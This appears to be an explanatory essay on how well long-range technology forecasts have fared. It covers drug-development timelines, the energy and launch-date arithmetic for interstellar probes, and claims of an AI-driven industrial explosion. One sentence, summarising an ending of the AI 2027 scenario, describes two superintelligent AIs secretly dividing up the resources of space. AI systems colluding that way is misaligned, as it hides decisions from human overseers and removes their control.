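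That is a very good score for forecasts made 20 years or more in advance, and the scoring rules contributed to it. A tested prototype anywhere in the world counted as success, even if no army had bought it. Kott and Perconti also removed vague statements and the forecasters' caveats. They cite a 2013 study by Fye and colleagues in which only 14 percent of forecasts more than ten years ahead succeeded. Fye's rule required the event to happen within 30 percent of the predicted wait, so a technology forecast for 20 years ahead had to arrive between years 14 and 26. A technology that arrived after five years would fail Fye's test but pass Kott and Perconti's.

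Neither rule penalises forecasters for what they failed to foresee. Kott and Perconti call this a profound limitation, because an army can lose a war to a weapon that nobody predicted.

Older forecasts were about as accurate as Kahn and Wiener's. *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) found that fewer than half of the American predictions from those years had come true or were coming true, and that experts were hardly better at predicting than anyone else.

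Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of Open Philanthropy, commissioned the consultancy Arb Research to score old predictions by the science-fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. He wanted to know whether past futurists' records justify ignoring long-range forecasts. In *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* (2022), he concluded that the three had made many mistakes, but not enough to show that looking decades ahead is hopeless.

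Luu assessed a different set of forecasters and reached a much more pessimistic conclusion. The physicist Michio Kaku scored 3 percent and the futurist Patrick Dixon 10 percent, close to Kurzweil's 7 percent. Luu's better forecasters knew one industry deeply, such as the programmer Steve Yegge, who scored 50 percent. This seems to contradict Wise's finding about experts. Wise's comparison is more reliable, because Luu chose the better forecasters from memory, as Luu acknowledges, and people tend to remember those who turned out to be right.

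### Why information technology is easier to forecast

Albright attributes the success of computing forecasts to steady trends. By 1967 computers were visibly becoming more capable and cheaper. Falling costs also let more people experiment with them, which kept the trend going. Drexler's record fits this explanation. In 1986 he also predicted a worldwide system of linked documents within a decade, and the World Wide Web opened to the public in 1991.

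Information technology also has short test cycles. A programmer can try a change in minutes and copy a successful program at almost no cost, while someone developing a vehicle or a medicine must build each version and wait to see how it performs. But steady trends alone don't let forecasters predict precise dates, as Kurzweil's forecasts of computing power show.

Kurzweil was wrong about ageing because he treated medicine as an information technology. He wrote in 2006 that biology had become one, with the cost of sequencing halving every year. He was nearly right about sequencing. The US National Human Genome Research Institute put the cost of reading a human genome at about $95 million in 2001 and $500 in 2022, a halving every 14 months. But American life expectancy rose by little more than a year over roughly the same period. Unlike reading a gene, changing what it does in a living person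 and waiting to see the effect is not an information problem.

Long development times can help forecasters. Kott and Perconti note that a major American weapons programme takes about two decades from concept to first use, often after ten years or more of basic research. A forecaster in 1996 could therefore see much of the military equipment of 2020 already in development. Drexler had no such projects to study, because nobody was building a molecular assembler.

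### From an AI-designed drug to a pharmacy

Medicines provide a good measure of the fixed delay, D, because companies record when each stage begins. The trade group BIO calculated that drugs approved in the United States between 2011 and 2020 took an average of 10.5 years from the first human trial to approval.

The best-documented case of AI design is rentosertib, a drug for a fatal scarring of the lungs. The company Insilico Medicine used AI to choose the biological target and design the molecule. It had a candidate in about 18 months and began human tests within 30 months, in late 2021. In June 2025, *Nature Medicine* published the results of a trial in 71 patients. Over 12 weeks, lung capacity rose by 98 millilitres in patients on the highest dose and fell by 20 millilitres in those on a placebo.

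If the drug succeeds and the remaining stages take the average time, approval will come in about 2032, 13 years after the project began. Designing the molecule instantly would have saved only 18 months. A drug that enters human trials in 2027 would reach pharmacies in about 2037, five years after Kurzweil's latest date for escape velocity. He can be right only if the necessary treatments are already in trials or the trials become much shorter.

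The time needed to develop a vaccine can fall from ten years to less than one. Moderna settled the design of its covid vaccine two days after Chinese scientists published the virus's genome in January 2020, and American regulators authorised it that December. Governments paid for trials and production to overlap, and infections were so common that a large trial produced a result within months. Even then, design took under 1 percent of the time.

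Treatments for ageing take years to test. A proposed American trial of metformin, a diabetes drug that may delay the diseases of old age, would follow 3,000 people for six years.

In an interview with Science Friday, Kurzweil said that scientists would work through "all kinds of diseases using simulated biology". His evidence was AlphaFold 2, which increased the number of protein shapes from the 170,000 that people had worked out to 200 million. This is a thousandfold gain in knowledge of shapes, but a protein's shape doesn't show what a drug will do to a whole body over ten years, and no existing simulation can replace a human trial. Regulators have begun to accept simulation at an earlier stage. In April 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration announced a plan to replace animal tests for some drugs with methods that include computer models, which could shorten the work before human trials.

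Simulation may help more by improving the choice of drugs to test. About 8 percent of drugs that enter human trials win approval. If better predictions raised this to 40 percent, the same number of trials would produce five times as many medicines, though each trial would take as long as before. A blood test that reliably measured ageing would shorten the trials themselves, because researchers would not have to wait for people to fall ill. But they would first have to show that the test predicts illness and death, which takes years.

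Robotic laboratories already speed up chemistry. In 2020 a mobile robot at the University of Liverpool carried out 688 experiments in eight days and found a catalyst mixture six times as active as the one it started with. Biology has some slower steps that robots can't speed up. A laboratory mouse lives for two to three years, so a study of whether a treatment lengthens its life takes about that long, even if a robotic laboratory runs a thousand such studies at once.

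## What interstellar travel within decades would require

Interstellar travel has a minimum duration that smarter machines could not shorten unless present physics is wrong. The nearest star system, Alpha Centauri, is about 4.3 light years away, so even a ship moving at almost the speed of light would need more than four years to get there. Any ship that engineers can now describe in detail would take much longer, and someone would first have to build it and find the energy to launch it.

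### What the forecasters said

In mid-2025 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, told *Wired* that if everything went well, AI would bring an era in which "we travel to the stars and colonize the galaxy". He added, "I think that will begin to happen in 2030." *Top Google exec says AI will rival humans in just 5 years* (Burleigh, 2025) quotes both statements.

By "that," Hassabis may have meant that the era of flourishing would begin in 2030 and that star travel would follow later. He expected AGI in five to ten years, which means 2030 to 2035. Taken literally, his statement has colonization starting in 2030, the earliest year in which he expected the AGI that would make it possible.

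In *Google DeepMind CEO Says AI Will Let Us "Colonize the Galaxy"*, Wilkins objects that even a ship launched within a year and travelling at the speed of light could not reach the nearest star by 2030. This doesn't rule out what Hassabis said, because a voyage begins when the ship leaves.

Hassabis was vaguer in 2026. In the interview printed in Fortune's *How Demis Hassabis is leading Google through an innovator’s dilemma* (2026), he expected a "new golden era of discovery" in 10 to 15 years. A world of abundance would follow, in which people could use new energy sources to travel to the stars, but he gave no date for it. Lichtenberg (2026), reporting the same interview in *Google’s Nobel-winning AI leader sees a ‘renaissance’ ahead*, linked interstellar travel to the 15-year timeline, which Hassabis had not done. In May, according to Axios' *DeepMind CEO*, Hassabis still expected AGI in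 about 2030 and thought 2029 was possible. His AGI date has therefore hardly moved, but he no longer gives a date for interstellar travel, so nobody can score that part of the forecast.

Sam Altman made a weaker claim in *The Gentle Singularity* in June 2025. He speculated about what people might have discovered by 2035, and wrote that "maybe" they would solve high-energy physics one year and start colonizing space the next. A small base on the Moon would count as a start, and because he wrote "maybe", the claim wouldn't be wrong even if neither happened.

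Kurzweil's claim is much larger and has no firm date. In *The Singularity Is Near*, he predicted that the last stage of history would begin after the singularity, when intelligence would spread from Earth and fill the matter and energy around it. Machines would do most of the travelling, rather than human bodies. He thought the pace would depend on whether the speed of light is an absolute limit, and hoped that a vast intelligence might find a way around it.

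*AI 2027* dates space expansion only within the solar system. In the ending where AI companies keep racing, robots spread among the planets from 2030, and by 2035 they have launched trillions of tons of planetary material and turned it into rings of satellites around the Sun. The scenario mentions the distance to Alpha Centauri but gives no departure date. In the other ending, two superintelligent AIs secretly divide up the resources of space in July 2028, long before either can reach them. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, by one of the scenario's co-authors, puts the start of space colonization at the very end of the 2020s or in the early 2030s.

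Even the solar-system version is extremely ambitious. Permanently lifting one trillion tonnes of rock off the Earth takes about 6 × 10^22 joules, more than a century of the world's present energy use. Lifting it off the Moon, where gravity is weaker, takes about five years' worth.

None of these forecasters gave a date for reaching another star.

### Leaving and arriving

By one definition, interstellar travel began in 2012, when the Voyager 1 probe left the region filled by particles streaming from the Sun. The probe moves at about 17 kilometres a second and would need some 76,000 years to cover the distance to Alpha Centauri. A forecast of interstellar travel therefore means little unless it specifies what will travel and how long the trip may take.

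Both choices affect how much energy the trip needs. Kinetic energy is ½mv², where m is mass and v is speed, so doubling the mass doubles the energy and doubling the speed quadruples it. A craft that has to stop at its destination needs roughly the same amount again to brake. The table shows the minimum energy for three kinds of craft, unrealistically assuming that none is wasted. The masses of the larger two come from a 2010 conference paper by Marc Millis of the Tau Zero Foundation, which supports research on interstellar flight. World energy use is about 18 terawatts (18 trillion watts), or 5.7 × 10^20 joules a year, according to *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a 2026 series by Damon Binder of the grant-maker Coefficient Giving.

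| Craft | Mass | Speed (share of light speed) | Trip | Minimum energy | Compared with a year of world energy use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny probe that flies past | 1 gram | 20% | 22 years | 1.8 × 10^12 J | 3 billionths |
| Heavy probe that stops | 10 tonnes | 6% | 71 years | 3.3 × 10^18 J | 0.6% |
| Ship for 500 people that stops | 25,000 tonnes | 6% | 71 years | 8 × 10^21 J | 14 times as much |

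The crewed ship needs more than four billion times as much energy as the probe. It also has to keep people alive for 71 years without resupply. The best-known attempt at a sealed habitat, Biosphere 2 in Arizona, housed eight people for two years from 1991, and its managers had to pump in oxygen.

Passengers might not need bodies, however. If engineers could copy human minds into computers, or if people were content to send AI, the crew could fit into the heavy probe. A physicist commenting on Centauri Dreams' *Early Interstellar Missions and Energy* (2010) thought this would make matters worse, because any journey seems longer to a faster mind. To a mind that thinks a thousand times faster than a person, 71 years would feel like 71,000. But switching the computer off for the trip would largely avoid this problem.

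### The tiny probe and Breakthrough Starshot

The tiny probe is the only one of these craft that anyone has seriously tried to develop. In 2016 the investor Yuri Milner announced Breakthrough Starshot alongside Stephen Hawking and promised $100 million for research. The plan was to attach a chip weighing about a gram to a reflective sail a few metres across, put it in orbit, and push it with lasers on the ground. The lasers would deliver about 100 gigawatts for several minutes, accelerating the sail to a fifth of the speed of light. The planners hoped to launch in about 2036 and receive the first pictures in about 2062.

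A 100-gigawatt beam running for ten minutes would deliver 6 × 10^13 joules, about as much energy as five Space Shuttle launches used, so energy is not the main difficulty. Making a sail that survives the beam is much harder, because if it absorbed even one part in 100,000 of the light, a megawatt of heat would go into a few grams of material. The probe would then spend less than an hour and a half within one Earth–Sun distance of its target, and it would have to send its pictures across four light years with a transmitter weighing less than a paper clip.

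Starshot, the one interstellar project with a rich backer and a target date, stalled within ten years, well before engineers could find out whether these problems had solutions. *Scientific American* reported in 2025 that the project was on hold and had spent only a small part of the promised money. Superhuman AI might well design a better sail, and the tiny probe would not require explosive economic growth, but someone would still have to pay for the lasers.

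### Millis's calculation

Energy is a constraint for the heavy probe, and Millis (2010), in *Energy, Incessant Obsolescence, and the First Interstellar Missions*, used it to estimate a launch date. He wanted a probe that would stop at Alpha Centauri, because one flying past at 6 percent of light speed would be close to the star for less than five hours. That is too little time to justify waiting 71 years for the trip and four more for the signal to come back.

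The probe has to reach 1.8 × 10^7 metres a second and later lose that speed, which takes 3.3 × 10^18 joules in all. Millis then estimated how much energy people would be willing to use. He calculated that Space Shuttle launches in 1985, the Shuttle's busiest year, took 1.3 millionths of all the energy the United States used. He assumed the whole world would one day give interstellar missions the same share.

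In 2007 the world produced 5.0 × 10^20 joules, so that share came to 6.5 × 10^14 joules, about 5,000 times too little. World energy production had grown by an average of 1.89 percent a year since 1980. The wait is therefore

years = ln(E/(f × P))/ln(1 + g)

where E is the energy the mission needs, f is the share people give it, P is the world's annual energy and g is the growth rate. With Millis's numbers this comes to 456 years, which puts the launch in 2463 and the arrival in 2534.

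The launch date is very uncertain. It comes in 2247 if energy grows one standard deviation faster than average, at 3.62 percent a year, and in 7343 if it grows one standard deviation slower, at 0.16 percent. Millis also considered a rocket with an exhaust speed of 3 percent of light speed, far beyond any existing engine. It would need seven times as much energy, because it has to carry about 54 tonnes of fuel for each tonne of probe, and it would leave in 2566.

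His colony ship would leave much earlier, in about 2196, but only because it has no destination and needs just enough energy to escape the Sun's gravity. At its departure speed of 42 kilometres a second, it would take about 31,000 years to reach Alpha Centauri.

Millis found support in two older studies that also put the first interstellar mission about two centuries away. Freeman Dyson reasoned from economic growth in 1968, and Brice Cassenti from improvements in spacecraft speed in 1982. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because all three estimates extend slow historical trends, and all three would be wrong if AI broke those trends.

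### Changing one assumption at a time

Most of the 456 years come from Millis's assumption that spaceflight would get only a tiny share of energy. The probe needs about two days of the world's present energy use. As electricity at five cents a kilowatt-hour, that would cost roughly $46 billion, which large governments can afford. People also put more effort into spaceflight than its share of energy suggests. In 1985 the Shuttle's launches used about a millionth of American energy, but NASA's budget was more than a thousandth of the American economy.

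The table starts from Millis's 2007 figures and changes only the growth rate and the share:

| Annual growth in energy | Wait with Millis's share | Wait with a share of one in a thousand |
|---|---|---|
| 1.89% | 456 years | 101 years |
| 10% | 90 years | 20 years |
| 30% | 33 years | 7 years |

Either change alone shortens the estimated wait by centuries. Together, they would have allowed a launch in 2014, but neither the growth nor the generous allocation of resources occurred.

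Millis also assumed that the mission would collect all its energy within one year, and thought that spreading this over several years would change the date only slightly. At his own growth rate, however, collecting the energy over ten years would make the launch more than a century earlier, in about 2345.

Starting from 18 terawatts in 2026 gives these launch dates:

| Annual growth in energy | Launch with Millis's share | Launch with a share of one in a thousand |
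|---|---|---|
| 1.89% | 2475 | 2120 |
| 10% | 2114 | 2044 |
| 30% | 2058 | 2033 |
| 100% (doubling every year) | 2038 | 2029 |

The top left date is 12 years later than the one Millis gave because world energy seems to have grown by less than 1 percent a year since 2007. The two sources may count energy slightly differently, but growth has not accelerated.

These are all departure dates. The trip takes 71 years, so even a probe that left today would not arrive until 2097. The dates are also based on a perfect engine and include no time for inventing, building or testing the probe.

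### Whether an economy could grow that fast

An economy that grows 10 percent a year doubles about every seven years. China came close to that rate for decades while catching up with richer countries. At 30 percent a year, an economy doubles every two years and eight months, and no large economy has ever kept that up.

People who expect much faster growth argue that labour has always held it back, because a country can't manufacture workers the way it manufactures machines. If robots do the work, they can build more robots, along with the mines, power stations and factories those robots need. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) describes three stages. AI would first direct human workers, which might raise output about tenfold. Fully automated factories would follow, initially doubling in number about once a year. Later, advanced nanotechnology might cut the doubling time to days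 or weeks. Forethought expects all this to start later than an intelligence explosion and to go more slowly, partly because robot technology improves more slowly than AI.

*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) estimates the doubling time of economic output from US government tables that show what each of 402 industries buys from the others, such as the electricity and ore an aluminium smelter uses. These tables make it possible to calculate how fast the economy could double if everything it produced went into growth. Today people consume about four fifths of what they produce, and most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment. Binder replaced the workers in the calculation with robots and computer chips and found that output could double about once a year using the production methods of 2017. If people reinvested only half the output, it would double every 20 months.

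These are maximum rates for an economy that already consists mostly of automated factories, and building those would take time. Binder expects electricity generation to take about four years to double after AGI arrives, and another two to double again. In a later part of his series, he considers better methods and shortens his central estimate to between four and eight months per doubling.

The calculation is useful because it replaces a vague claim about explosive growth with measurable quantities, but it doesn't show that such growth will happen. Most economists expect AI to add a few percentage points to growth at best, according to the opening part of the series. They mainly dispute the premise that machines will do nearly all the work, and tables of what industries buy can't show whether machines will. Binder replies that even if people still had to do one task in 20, a shortage of workers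 would not hold back growth until the economy was 20 times larger.

Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* finds that robot production doubles about every three years on average. Production of humanoid robots has grown much faster, doubling every six months from 2022 to 2025, but companies made only about 16,000 in 2025. The supply of high-precision gears currently limits production to about 500,000 a year, and at the recent pace manufacturers would reach that limit in 2028. In the *AI 2027* scenario, by contrast, factories make a million robots a month by the end of 2028.

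Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg worked out the most extreme version in *Eternity in Six Hours* (2013). They imagined machines on Mercury that mine the planet, make solar collectors and put them into orbit around the Sun. The collectors send back power for more mining. They assumed turning rock into working collectors takes five years, and calculated that the machines would take Mercury apart in 31 years, with most of the material leaving in the last four. The finished swarm could then launch probes towards every galaxy within reach using about six hours of the Sun's output.

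By Millis's method, people would not control the Sun's whole energy output until 3652. Armstrong and Sandberg's calculation uses the same physics, and the results differ almost entirely because their machines can copy themselves without people. Living cells prove that self-copying machinery is possible, but nobody has built a factory that can do it. Armstrong and Sandberg wanted to show what an advanced civilization could do, so they counted their 31 years from when the first such factory starts work and did not predict when that would be.

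### Materials, heat, testing and politics

Energy production limits fast growth more than any other industry. *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates that in an economy running on today's solar panels, the power sector needs about 1.6 years of output to replace itself, so the whole economy could not double in much less than a year and a half. Binder has designed a minimal system of thin panels that last only a year. In theory, this system could double in two to four weeks, but it has not been built, and it relies on a type of solar cell that no company yet makes on a large scale.

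Metals and minerals would run short later. Binder's solar power system would exhaust known reserves of iodine and caesium at around 100 terawatts, and of tin at around 1,000. Engineers can probably find substitutes or mine poorer ores, so these shortages would delay expansion more than limit it. Advanced chips may be harder to supply because their supply chains are long. A reader of the series thought chips were the most likely bottleneck but didn't think they would prevent fast growth.

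The size of the planet is a firmer limit. Solar panels on all the world's land would supply about 6,000 terawatts. With a share of one in a thousand, the world would have to use 105 terawatts to launch the heavy probe, well within that limit. With Millis's share, it would have to use 80,000 terawatts. Producing that much with nuclear power stations would release heat equal to about two thirds of the sunlight the Earth absorbs, warming the planet by tens of degrees. The launch dates of 2038 and 2058 in the table above are therefore impossible unless most industry has moved into space by then.

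Testing sets a different kind of limit, because engineers can't quickly check whether the electronics will still work after 71 years. It is somewhat encouraging that both Voyager probes were still sending data in 2025, 48 years after launch, but they travel about a thousand times more slowly than a craft at 6 percent of light speed would. Engineers could check the engine and the shielding fairly quickly, since a test craft at that speed would travel a thousand times the distance from the Earth to the Sun in about three months. The shielding matters because a grain of dust weighing a milligram would hit the craft with the energy of about 39 kilograms of TNT.

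Governments may also object. The heavy probe would arrive with energy equal to about 390 megatons of TNT, nearly eight times the largest nuclear bomb ever exploded, and any machine that could launch it towards a star could also be aimed at a city. Binder argues that nobody could stop an industrial explosion for long, because any country that allowed the robots would become vastly richer. This is plausible if AI and robots spread easily, but less so if a few countries control the chips. According to Rodriguez and Cox, the *AI 2027* team has since published a scenario it would prefer, in which America and China agree to delay superintelligence until 2040. Such an agreement would postpone every date that depends on superintelligence.

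### When to leave

Faster progress also gives people a reason to delay the launch. If engines keep improving, a later ship may overtake an earlier one, and the first crew to leave may find the destination already occupied. Andrew Kennedy analysed this problem in 2006 and called it the "wait calculation".

Suppose the best available speed rises by 2 percent a year. Waiting one more year then makes the trip about 2 percent shorter. That saves four years on a 200-year trip, so travellers who wait arrive sooner, but only about seven months on a 30-year trip, so they arrive later. When the trip takes 50 years, the time saved equals the year spent waiting, and travellers should leave then to arrive as early as possible. In general, if speed grows at a rate r per year, travellers arrive soonest by leaving when the trip time has fallen to 1/r years.

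Millis had not finished a version based on energy when he presented his paper, but the rule can be applied to his numbers. Because energy rises with the square of speed, energy growth of 1.89 percent a year raises the attainable speed by about 0.94 percent a year. The best trip then takes 107 years instead of 71. A slower probe could leave in 2419 and arrive in 2526, eight years before the one Millis described.

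With very fast growth the advice reverses, and the 71-year trip becomes far too slow. Suppose AGI arrives, electricity generation doubles in four years and again in two, as Binder expects, and then doubles every year. Suppose also that people give the probe a thousandth of the world's energy. The 10-tonne probe would then take this long at different speeds:

| Speed (share of light speed) | World power required | Years from AGI to launch | Trip | Years from AGI to arrival |
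|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 105 TW | 7 | 71 years | 78 |
| 20% | 1,200 TW | 10 | 22 years | 32 |
| 50% | 8,800 TW | 13 | 9 years | 22 |

The fastest probe would arrive first despite launching last. It would need more power than solar panels covering all the Earth's land could supply, so it would have to wait for power stations in space or get a larger share of the available power. The probe travelling at 20 percent of light speed would stay within that limit. If AGI came in 2030, that probe could arrive in 2062, or around 2066 if the later doublings took two years each.

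A heavy probe is arithmetically possible "within decades", but the table leaves out any delays in designing, building and testing it, and any energy the engine wastes. An engine that wasted nine tenths of its energy would require only about three more years of growth, but sending the probe at 20 percent of light speed would then take a world using 12,000 terawatts, twice what the land could supply. A probe pushed by a laser on Earth would also be hard to stop at its destination.

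### The assumptions behind "within decades"

The claim needs different assumptions for different craft. A tiny probe that flies past a star doesn't depend on a singularity at all, while a heavy probe or a crewed ship depends on nearly everything in this list:

| Assumption | Craft that need it | Evidence in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI that can do nearly all human intellectual work arrives soon | Heavy probe, crewed ship | Some: rapid progress, but no such AI yet |
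| Robots build factories and more robots with almost no human help | Heavy probe, crewed ship | Little: no factory can copy itself |
| Energy production doubles every year or two for about a decade | Heavy probe, crewed ship | None from history; calculations suggest it is possible after full automation |
| People give the mission about a thousandth of the world's energy | Heavy probe, crewed ship | None: the Shuttle's share at its peak was about 770 times smaller |
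| An engine or laser can reach at least 6 percent of light speed | All | Known physics allows it, but the fastest spacecraft so far reached 0.06 percent |
| A sail survives an extremely powerful laser | Tiny probe | Little: no full-scale test |
| The craft can brake at its destination | Heavy probe, crewed ship | None at this speed |
| The craft keeps working for decades and survives dust | All | Partial: the Voyagers have lasted, but at far lower speeds |
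| People can live for decades in a sealed ship | Crewed ship, unless the crew is digital | None: the best-known attempt lasted two years and needed extra oxygen |
| Governments allow the growth and the launch | All, though the tiny probe needs only the launch | Unknown |
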